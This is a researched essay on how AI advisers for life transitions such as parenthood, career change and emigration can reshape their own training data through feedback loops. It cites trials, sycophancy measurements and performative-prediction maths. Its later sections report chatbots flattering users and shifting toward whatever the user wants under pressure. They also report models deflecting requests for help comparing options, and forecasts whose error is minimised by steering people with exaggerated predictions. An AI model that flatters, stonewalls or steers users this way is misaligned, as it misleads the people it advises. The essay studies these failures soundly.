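# Feedback loops when AI advice about life transitions shapes who undergoes them

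## How advice about a life transition can change the data behind it

Life transitions are large, hard-to-reverse changes in a person's life, such as becoming a parent, changing career or moving to another country. An AI system that advises people about these transitions can change the data its advice is based on. The system can forecast how someone will feel about a transition by learning from people who have already made it. If people act on the forecast, the system influences who makes the transition next and how it goes for them, and those people then supply the next round of data. This feedback loop may correct errors in the advice, but it may also preserve them or create new ones, and it may make people's lives and values more alike.

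### The steps of the loop

Suppose that Ruth, who is thirty-four and undecided about having a child, asks an adviser whether to have one. An adviser here is any AI system whose output bears on whether someone makes a transition, such as a recommender or a general chatbot. Ruth's adviser bases its answer on reports from parents. Each parent described their life before the birth (age, work, income, how much they had wanted a child) and said, a few years later, whether they were glad to have had one. Parents who are glad count as endorsing the transition.

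The developers fit a model to these reports, adjusting it until it predicts from the earlier facts which parents endorse the transition. The model then uses Ruth's own facts to produce a value forecast, which is a prediction of her post-experience values made before the transition. These values are what she will care about and how she will judge the change once she has lived through it. Suppose the forecast is a 70% chance that she will be glad. The adviser turns that number into advice, which may be an outright recommendation or only a warmly worded paragraph.

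If Ruth has a child, she fills in a survey of her own some years later. The developers add her report to their data and refit the model, a step known as retraining. The next person in her position then gets a forecast that depends a little on what happened to Ruth. If Ruth decides against having a child, she never reports on parenthood, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

The feedback loop can break at any point. Ruth may ignore the advice, she may follow it but never fill in a survey, or the developers may never refit the model.

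### Why reports from parents look like the right evidence

Instead of relying on statistics, a prospective parent could imagine life with a child and compare it with life without one. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that this method fails. She calls having a first child epistemically transformative because nobody can know what the experience is like without having it. She compares the prospective parent to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, yet learns something when she first sees red. For most people, a first child is also personally transformative, since it may replace some of their core preferences with very different ones. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes a person in both ways. The choice is also final, since,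 as Paul points out in *Choosing the self we want to be*, someone who gives a child up for adoption is still a biological parent.

If Ruth cannot imagine what parenthood would be like for her, it seems sensible to ask parents, and a model fitted to thousands of them seems better than a few friends. Paul considered a similar idea, that people should set aside their own projections and choose by survey results. She objected that the results were mixed, and that many measures showed lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home than among other adults, without showing which kinds of people would do well. She also found this way of choosing bizarre, because someone who had always expected a child to make her happy would have to stay childless because of other people's answers. Paul allowed that later research might identify the traits of parents who do well, though she suspected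 that more evidence would help only to a limited extent. A value forecast tailored to Ruth would be an attempt at that research.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience beforehand without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair closet that thousands of customers have entered, all of whom valued what happened inside. A newcomer who has no idea what happens there still has an excellent reason to go in. Such estimates can draw on testimony, other people's behaviour and one's own similar experiences. They grant that evidence about parenthood is often sparse or messy, and that changing preferences are a hard problem for decision theory, but they regard both as familiar difficulties. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise holds that a woman can choose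 rationally about motherhood by relying on what others say about its value.

This reply seems right but incomplete, and the kind of adviser Ruth consults depends on it being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a proposal by Richard Pettigrew that comes close to a design for such an adviser. He proposes collecting information on how people's preferences change after a transition, then weighting each possible set of later preferences by its probability.

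In this argument, the collection of reports is fixed, but a widely used adviser would change it. The closet's customers all chose to walk into a mystery closet. If a new flyer brought in people who dislike small dark spaces, the earlier customers' unanimous praise would be poor evidence about the newcomers. Sarah Moss makes a more exact version of this point, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that half of all people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot take 50% as her own chance of finding it miraculous. Advice can change the proportions of such groups among the people who go ahead, which changes the overall percentage even if no type of person finds the experience any better or worse than before.

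### Four effects of advice

Advice most directly affects who makes the transition. If an adviser encourages people with steady incomes to become parents and discourages everyone else, and people follow the advice, the mix of new parents will change, and so will the mix of later reports.

Advice may also change how the transition turns out for those who make it. Ruth, with her 70%, might go into parenthood confident and arrange more help, while a couple who went ahead against a pessimistic forecast might take every bad night as confirmation. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcomes or the population it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

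What people come to value is separate from how well things go. A long conversation about children may change Ruth's idea of a good life whether or not she has a child, and becoming a parent may change it further. Reports collected afterwards are poor evidence of whether people's values changed. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy imagine an experiment in which researchers randomly assign students to be bitten by a vampire. Every bitten student later reports a richer life and no wish to go back. The experiment shows that the bite caused the enthusiasm, but not whether it revealed a preference the students had all along or replaced their old preferences. Paul and Healy extend this worry to real events, including having a child. The adviser's data contain the same answer, "glad I did it", whether the experience revealed a preference or replaced one, so a model that predicts the answer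 well may be predicting that people will adapt.

The remaining effect is congestion, the loss in an option's value when many people are steered to it at once. It hardly matters for one couple's decision about a child, but it matters for choices about careers and places to live. If an adviser sends many people to the same city in the same year, rents rise and the good jobs fill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same pattern in traffic forecasts, where predicting that a road will be quiet draws drivers onto it and makes the prediction wrong.

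These effects can offset one another. Advice might send a city newcomers who suit it, which would improve their reports, while the increase in population made the city worse for everyone. The average report could then stay flat, and a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the advice had changed nothing.

### How the effects fit the published classification

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat a decision system based on machine learning (ML) as a chain of parts: the selection of a person from the population, the person's real characteristics, the features and outcomes that someone can measure, the model, and the decision. They name each feedback loop after the part that the decision feeds back to, and checked the scheme against 24 papers. The parenthood column below applies the scheme to Ruth's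 case.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Counterpart in advice on parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that works badly for them | Single people stop consulting the adviser |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Advice shifts how much Ruth values family life |
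| Feature | The measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Ruth's profile shows an interest in babies because the adviser kept showing her articles about them |
| ML model | The data for the next model | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans | Only people who had children report on having them |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | A confident forecast changes how Ruth prepares |

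The effect on how a transition turns out belongs to the outcome loop, and the effect on values belongs to the individual loop. The effect on who makes the transition resembles the sampling loop, but that loop concerns who uses the adviser. When Ruth uses it, follows its discouraging advice and has no child, her missing report on parenthood belongs to the ML model loop. The difference matters for repairing the data, because persuading single people to use the adviser again would not supply the missing reports from those it had talked out of parenthood. A later review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), concentrates on the ML model loop, which arises in recommenders because users give feedback only on the items they were shown.

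The scheme has no separate loop for crowding. Crowding would appear in the data as a change in outcomes, but other people's combined choices would cause that change, and the advice any one person received may have been sound for that person considered alone.

Advice also differs from lending because Ruth can ignore it, whereas a lender's refusal settles whether the applicant gets the loan. Every loop that starts from advice therefore has an extra link between what the adviser recommends and what the person does.

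A feedback loop can make matters better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with one item to offer and 1,000 users in two groups. For the sampling loop, they assumed that users who got no recommendation left, and that each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In a run with an individual loop, users' interests moved towards opposite extremes. With a feature loop, the system at first underestimated one group's interest but largely corrected the mistake as new clicks came in. Pagan and colleagues chose the rules of each run, so these results show what such loops can do, but not how strong they are in any real service.

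### When influence becomes a loop

Advice can change Ruth's mind without creating a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues borrow the distinction between closed and open loops from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. In a closed loop, a system's output returns to it as input, while in an open loop it does not. Pagan and colleagues specify that an effect on outcomes forms a loop only if someone reuses the outcome, for example as training data. An adviser that developers fitted to one old survey and never changed could sway a million couples without creating a loop through its data. Its errors would persist, but only because nobody had updated it.

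Some feedback loops can occur without retraining. A news recommender serves the same reader every day, so yesterday's articles can change the reader whom the unchanged model assesses today. When a person makes a transition only once, such as having a first child, the advice feeds back mainly by changing the forecasts given to other people, which requires retraining. A parent may not reach a considered verdict until five or ten years after the advice, when the developers have probably replaced the model that gave it. The new model is then trained on data from people whose lives the old one influenced.

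This kind of retraining can happen even if nobody set out to forecast values. Developers train chatbots on very large amounts of text, including people's accounts of how their lives have gone. If Ruth follows a chatbot's suggestion and later writes on a parents' forum about how glad or sorry she is, perhaps in phrases she picked up from the chatbot, her post may end up in the training text of a later version. So may her conversations, if the company uses them for training. The later chatbot would then answer questions about parenthood partly from experiences and wording that the earlier one had shaped. This possible feedback loop would be harder to spot than one in a survey-based adviser, because a forum post seldom records whose advice its writer took.

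### Which link each case tests

Each piece of the available evidence covers only part of the feedback loop. Experiments with chatbots and simulated future selves test whether people act on advice. A numerical model of a forecast that helps make itself true traces the forecast's effect on outcomes and then on retraining. A second numerical model, of a parenthood adviser that receives reports only from parents, isolates how a person's choice affects whether a report comes back.

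Location advice for skilled immigrants to Canada covers an earlier part of the loop, where records of people who have already moved are used to make a forecast and a recommendation for the next arrivals. Job recommendations at the French public employment service are relevant to crowding, since many job seekers may receive the same suggestion at once. Simulations in which a recommender's users become more alike test what happens when it is repeatedly retrained on choices it has already influenced. Other studies test whether chatbot advice makes people's values more alike, which can happen with or without retraining. None of the real systems covers the whole loop, so a strong result for one link doesn't show how strong the others are.

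## Chatbots and simulated future selves: whether people act on the advice

Advice can change who becomes a parent or emigrates only if people ask for it and then act on it. Company records give some idea of how often people ask chatbots about their own lives. It is harder to tell whether they act on the answers, because a chat log usually ends before the user has done anything. The most direct evidence comes from a British trial in which researchers questioned people again two to three weeks after they talked to a chatbot, and from an experiment in which young adults talked to simulated older versions of themselves.

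### How many people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how common such requests are on Claude, the company's chatbot. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out requests for personal guidance, defined as conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. This would include "Should I take this job?" but not a question about typical salaries in the trade. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, met the definition. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 12% relationships.

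Careers therefore accounted for about 1.5% of the filtered conversations, and relationships for about 0.7%. Some of these users were asking about life transitions, such as whether to move halfway across the world, but the categories do not separate these questions from smaller ones. A nurse thinking of leaving the profession and one wondering how to answer a manager's rude email would both fall under careers.

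A much higher figure for ChatGPT comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the New York Times. According to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, Kashmir Hill's article of 29 November 2026 reported that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concerned difficulties with other people. OpenAI has not published the document. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) cautions that the figures do not show how many different people ask, how often they ask, or whether the conversations lead to decisions outside the app.

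Estimates of how often people ask chatbots for guidance depend heavily on the category, so they don't establish that ChatGPT's users seek it two and a half times as often as Claude's. WBUR (2025), describing earlier research on ChatGPT, put relationship advice and talk about personal feelings at 1.9%. OpenAI's public statistics, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, put "practical guidance" at 28.1% of consumer messages in September 2026, but that category includes tutoring and how-to questions. A poll by Elon University researchers, reported by Newsday, counted people instead of conversations and found that 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. Many people evidently ask for advice about their lives, but none of these figures isolates those who are deciding whether to have a child, change career or emigrate.

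### The British trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 adults living in the UK, run in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and then talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024.

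The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a personal issue with the chatbot, from an area they had chosen. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions instead of general advice, and whether the chatbot could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. The ninth, a control group, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

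In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had acted on the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Access to personal details raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither the emphasis on safety nor the call for concrete actions reliably changed the share.

Much of the 75.6% figure may reflect how readily people try a suggestion from any pleasant conversation, or how readily they tell a researcher that they did. Members of the hobby group had not set out to discuss a personal problem, yet the chatbot still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and six in ten people later said they had followed its advice. The gap between the groups is about 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22), so it is doubtful that the 75.6% figure shows a chatbot can get three in four people to do what it recommends.

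The two groups received advice about different things, so that gap shows only that people report following personal advice more often than hobby advice, not how far advice changes a life decision. If GPT-4o encouraged a man to ask for a pay rise and he did, he counts as having followed the advice even if he already meant to ask. To find out how many people acted differently because of the advice, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems and no advice about them.

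The percentages also rely on self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that seems expected of them. If both groups exaggerated equally, both percentages would be too high but the gap between them would be about right. But someone who had spent 20 minutes discussing a failing relationship might feel more pressure to report some action than someone who had talked about fishing, which would make the gap too large as well. Even a truthful yes could mean that a person had tried only one of many suggestions. Participants whose conversations contained a higher density of advice were indeed more likely to report following it, but the researchers did not vary the density themselves, so they cannot say that it was the cause.

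### Careers, high stakes and the people who follow advice

Among people who discussed careers, 64.8% reported following the advice, compared with 73.0% for health and 70.5% for relationships. Only the difference between careers and health was statistically clear. All three topic figures are below the 75.6% for the advice groups as a whole, so the topic comparison probably counts participants differently. The small gap between careers and the 59.5% for hobbies is therefore weak evidence that career advice has little effect. Participants also chose their own topics, and two or three weeks may be too short to act on much career advice.

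Luettgau and colleagues checked whether people followed only trivial suggestions. They had a language model rate the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, then combined the ratings into a single measure of stakes. Participants reported following high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, which was not reliably different from the rate for low-stakes advice. For the problems participants described as most severe, they reported following the advice 62% of the time.

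This is the trial's most relevant result for life transitions. The top level of the consequence scale covered marriage, divorce and major career changes, but very few conversations reached the top band of the combined measure, and Luettgau and colleagues say that participants mostly raised relatively low-stakes issues. The top category on the time scale was "8+ hours", which would include both redecorating a bedroom and emigrating. The results give some reason to doubt that people automatically become more cautious as the stakes rise, but they do not show that 60% of people would change career because a chatbot recommended it.

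Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. If the same pattern held for life transitions, an adviser that encouraged everyone equally would still change the mix of people who went ahead, because some groups would be more likely to follow its advice. A developer who checked only whether the recommendations treated these groups equally would miss the change.

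### Following advice and feeling better

In the trial, Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up, using questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. Participants whose chatbot had seen their personal details did slightly better than other advice-seekers, but no better than the hobby group.

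People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. The difference was just as large in the hobby group. This may be because acting on a suggestion is good for people whatever the subject, or because people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, but the trial cannot distinguish these explanations.

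This finding could be a problem for systems that learn from their users. If developers asked people whether an adviser had helped and retrained it on the answers, those who followed its advice would rate it favourably even if the particular advice had made no difference. The developers could then mistake those ratings for evidence that the adviser had chosen well. The British trial did not test this possibility because it involved no retraining, but its results suggest that satisfaction among people who follow advice is weak evidence that the advice was good.

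### What happens with repeated use

One 20-minute conversation is a limited test of a service that people may consult every day. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the four-point effect of personal details may be a lower bound, because commercial chatbots can draw on dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot on five consecutive days about assigned relationship topics, such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of an intake survey, and a third had no personal information.

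Repeated exposure affected how competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Talking to the chatbot could also change how willing they said they were to seek advice from other people. These results are mainly about whether someone returns to the chatbot and what they tell it. They don't show whether a chatbot that remembers months of doubts about a marriage has more influence on the decision to leave.

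Real conversations provide some evidence that people act on chatbots' advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It describes people who asked for complete romantic messages, appeared to send them word for word and came straight back for the next instruction. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The evidence that people acted depends on what they chose to tell Claude afterwards, so it leaves out anyone who acted and never returned.

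Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Developers commonly use people's preferences to train chatbots. Users can rate a conversation within minutes, but they may need years to judge whether a divorce or a new career was a good decision. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore reinforce advice that people liked hearing before anyone knew how it had turned out.

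### Talking to a future self

The British trial could not show whether a chatbot had pushed anyone towards one choice over another. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to answering this by randomly varying which possible future people encountered. The experiment, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), involved 192 people aged 18 to 28. Each named an important decision for the coming year that they were unsure about, gave two options and said which one they were leaning towards. The decisions concerned education, careers, relationships and moving elsewhere.

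Participants then answered questions about their lives and about the work, family, finances and lifestyle they hoped to have in 30 years. They also supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face, copied the voice and used a language model to chat as the participant's older self, who had supposedly lived with one of the options for 30 years.

The study had five groups. The control group imagined their futures with written guidance and met no avatar. One group met a future self who had taken option A, another met one who had taken option B, and a third met both. The last group met both, plus a future self who had taken an option that the system had generated from the participant's goals and values. For instance, someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer might meet a bioengineering professor. Afterwards, participants stated their decision again.

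People who met only one future self moved towards that self's option more often than the control group. Those who met both also changed their minds more often than the control group, but in both directions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the effect of the added option the most striking, as more people adopted a new alternative than in the control group.

The random assignment makes this better evidence of influence than a high rate of self-reported compliance. If an adviser shows people only the life in which they emigrated, more of them will probably say they want to emigrate. Showing both lives avoids that one-sided push but still affects people's choices. If equal numbers switch in each direction, the same number choose to emigrate, but they are not all the same people. Emigrants' later reports could then change even though emigrating had become no more popular.

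The result for the third option is harder to interpret because no group read about the new option without also meeting an avatar who had lived it. A written suggestion of bioengineering might have worked as well as an animated face with the participant's own voice. The experiment was also small, with an average of 38 people per group. It recorded what participants said they would choose, but did not track whether anyone enrolled on a course or moved.

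Participants valued hearing the older self describe satisfaction with life and concrete achievements more than they valued a realistic face. Ruth wants much the same from her adviser, but the avatar had not lived the life it described. The system based the avatar's account of a satisfying life on hopes that the participant had written down before deciding, which is the kind of projection that Paul thinks fails for transformative experiences. Ruth's imagined adviser would at least learn from actual parents. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the avatars as simulations, not prophecies, and warn that language models can invent details. Even so, participants were more likely to change their choice when they found the conversation persuasive.

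### How models answer direct questions

A chatbot can also influence a decision without playing a character, by answering when someone asks what to do. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) put 100 such questions to five models, with 20 each on having children, quitting a job, ending a relationship, relocating and making a large investment. In one, a person who believed that a child would bring immense joy asked whether to start trying now.

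When the models could answer freely, they rarely told users what to do. The researchers had GPT-4o grade the replies against a list of safe behaviours, such as asking reflective questions and offering several perspectives, and unsafe ones, such as presenting one course of action as the only correct one. Every model scored 100% on quitting a job. On having children, four scored 100% and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 95%. The models differed more in how many questions they asked. GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies, while OpenAI's o4-mini asked six or more in 51%.

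A high score here means that a model left the decision to the user, not that it gave good advice. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost marks partly for telling people to leave clearly abusive relationships. A later benchmark, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), grades cautious replies in almost the opposite way. In one of its test questions, a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months asks whether to try therapy or separate. Replying that only the couple can decide counts as a failure, because the parent asked for help comparing the options. Cahyono and Subramanian's grading would tend to reward that reply.

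The disagreement relevant to the feedback loop is about how much influence an adviser should have. A model that turns every question back to the user may have little effect on who becomes a parent, but it also gives little help. A useful comparison of the options will sometimes change the user's decision, which also changes the later data.

### Pressure from the user

The models' answers were less steady when Cahyono and Subramanian had them answer on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no", where the midpoint was a request for more information. After each answer, the researchers applied one of seven kinds of pressure. When the user said they wanted to go ahead and demanded agreement, most models moved towards yes. When the user did not want to go ahead, almost all moved towards no, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat did so in more than 70% of cases. The o4-mini model hardly moved under any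 of the prompts.

Some of this movement may be reasonable. Ruth's wish to have a child is relevant to whether she should have one, so an adviser should consider it. But advice that always matches what the user already wants adds no information about how the transition will turn out. It might also have less effect on who goes ahead than its confident tone suggests, because it would mostly encourage people who were already inclined to.

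Anthropic measured a similar tendency, which it calls sycophancy, in conversations where users sought guidance from Claude. Sycophancy means excessive agreement or praise, such as telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan is the right call. An automatic grader found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not.

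A chatbot's agreement can affect what people intend to do next. Mediafax's *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* describes experiments with more than 2,400 participants, which Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. Participants who received overly approving replies about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

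Anthropic then identified how users pushed back and trained later models on artificial relationship conversations that reproduced this behavior. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationships. Anthropic cautions that it cannot credit the new training data with the whole improvement, because many things change between models. The results also depend on grading by another Claude model.

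This is a real case of conversations with one adviser shaping the next. However, Anthropic learned how people argued with Claude, but had no record of whether their relationships had improved. The retraining could therefore correct a visible fault in the advice without testing whether the advice had been right.

### The same odds in different words

Wording can change an answer even if the user applies no pressure. An adviser could describe Ruth's 70% chance of being glad as a 30% chance of not being glad. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such pairs in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, and education or careers, and gave each a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

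Models changed their answers in 32.4% of cases when given the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models were less affected but still changed some answers. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Most often, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and answered no when it read the chance of failure.

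The models' answers mostly changed in the same direction, towards caution when the text emphasised failure, so the changes would not largely cancel out across thousands of users as random ones would. A developer who always displayed forecasts as chances of regret might therefore discourage people who would have stayed undecided under the opposite wording. The wording also affected the models' risk ratings more when the chance of success was low, so it could influence people with poor forecasts the most. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7% by a fairly simple method, putting the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered.

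Models do not respond this strongly to every rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas, in which researchers paraphrased the phrases that carried the competing values. The models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% found when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. The two results are compatible because switching from success to failure shifts the emphasis in a way that paraphrasing does not, and because Zhang and colleagues also counted shifts into and out of uncertainty. Neither test covered having a child or emigrating, so it remains uncertain how steady the latest models are on those questions.

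### From a first step to a completed transition

None of these studies followed anyone from receiving the advice, through completing a life transition, to a considered judgment of it. If Ruth had taken part in the British trial, she could have talked to her partner or booked a medical appointment and reported two weeks later that she had followed the advice. In the MIT-led experiment, the researchers would have recorded her new preference at the end of the session. Anthropic's transcripts would have shown what she asked and how Claude replied, and the company says it would need follow-up interviews to learn what people did next.

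The missing period is long, and people can change course during it. Some may follow sensible advice for months and then meet an obstacle unrelated to the adviser. Their values may also shift. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found temporary changes in values after conversations with chatbots. Even if people usually follow the advice, their final decisions could go either way. For example, a chatbot might suggest that Ruth spend several weekends looking after her sister's baby before deciding whether to have a child. She could do that and then decide against having one.

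## A forecast that helps to make itself true

An encouraging forecast that leads Ruth to prepare better for parenthood helps to cause the result it predicted. Two small numerical examples show what can happen when developers retrain a model on results that its own forecasts have influenced. In both, everyone makes the transition whatever the advice, and everyone reports on it afterwards.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

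In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was meant to predict. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that at least one forecast will come true even though people react to it, as long as the result never jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing of a square. The possible forecasts run from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the result each forecast would produce is marked up the side. A forecast comes true wherever the two are equal, which is on the diagonal. If the result never jumps, the graph is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, and any such line must touch the diagonal.

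Suppose an adviser tells everyone about to make a transition that their chance of endorsing it later is *t*, and suppose the share who do endorse it is 0.3 + 0.5*t*. With these invented numbers, 30% of people endorse the transition if the forecast is 0, and 80% do if the forecast is 1. Only a forecast of 0.60 comes true, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60.

### Retraining towards a stable forecast

Developers would not know this formula, so they would issue a forecast, wait for the reports and refit the model. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, set out a mathematical framework for this process, which they called performative prediction. Its main component is a distribution map, which links each possible model to the data that using it would produce. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, developers look for the model that best fits a fixed set of data.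 In the example, the model is the single number *t*, and the map links it to a population in which a share of 0.3 + 0.5*t* endorse the transition.

Developers also need a measure of error. They can count an endorsement as 1 and anything else as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the result. On this measure, the best single forecast for any set of reports is the share of people who endorsed the transition.

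If the developers start with a forecast of 0.40, half of the people endorse the transition, so the refitted forecast is 0.50. That forecast raises the share to 55%, so the next forecast is 0.55, and the one after that is 0.575. The forecasts settle at 0.60, which is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is also calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of people who endorse the transition after receiving it, which is 60%.

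The loop has corrected the original forecast of 40%, which was too low for the people who received it. But it has not shown how many people would have been glad without an adviser, because the formula does not cover people who receive no forecast and retraining never produces data on them.

### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always settle. The 2020 paper proves that it does if sensitivity multiplied by smoothness, divided by strong convexity, is below 1.

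Sensitivity is how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The researchers measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if both were heaps of soil. Smoothness limits how sharply the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change a little. Strong convexity is the minimum amount by which the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point. The flatter the curve is there, the further a small change in the data can move the best-fitting model.

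In the example the sensitivity is 0.5, because raising the forecast by 10 points raises the share who endorse by 5 points. Smoothness and strong convexity are both 2 for squared error, so the ratio is also 0.5. By the theorem, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable forecast. Here the distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025.

Convergence takes few rounds, but each round can take years. If parents report five years after a birth, moving from 0.40 to 0.575 takes 15 years. The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but over 15 years, changes in childcare or housing could alter how people respond to a forecast before the model has adjusted to their old response.

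When the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can continue without ever settling. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Developers who start with a low forecast see an outcome of 1 and raise the forecast to 1, which produces an outcome of 0, so they lower it again. Advice about where to live could swing similarly if a favourable forecast filled a city until nobody liked it, while an unfavourable one kept it pleasant. Sudden jumps are also likely when an adviser uses a cutoff, such as recommending a transition only to people with a forecast above 50%.

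### Why the lowest error can come from steering

A stable forecast may not be the most accurate one. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use produces. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.30 − 0.10*t*, which falls as the forecast *t* rises. The optimal forecast is therefore 1, even though only 80% of the people who are told they are certain to be glad are glad afterwards.

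Splitting the error into two parts explains this seemingly odd result. One part arises because people's outcomes vary, so no single forecast can match everyone's. The other is due to the gap between the forecast and the share of people who endorse the transition.

| Forecast | Share who endorse | Error from varied outcomes | Error from the gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
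| 0.60 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 1 is too high by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the error. But it also makes people's outcomes more alike and so easier to predict, which removes 0.08 compared with the stable forecast. Minimizing error therefore favors an exaggerated forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits the existing data better, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. If the developers tested a forecast of 1 on reports from people who had been told 0.60, its error would be 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the forecast of 0.60. The forecast of 1 does better only after the developers use it and people respond, so the improvement comes entirely from steering.

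The same incentive can push people towards regret. Suppose the share who endorse is 0.2 + 0.5*t* instead. Retraining then settles at 0.40, but the expected squared error is 0.20 + 0.10*t*, so the adviser minimises it by telling everyone they have no chance of being glad. Only 20% are then glad, half as many as under the stable forecast. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out more generally that squared error doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good.

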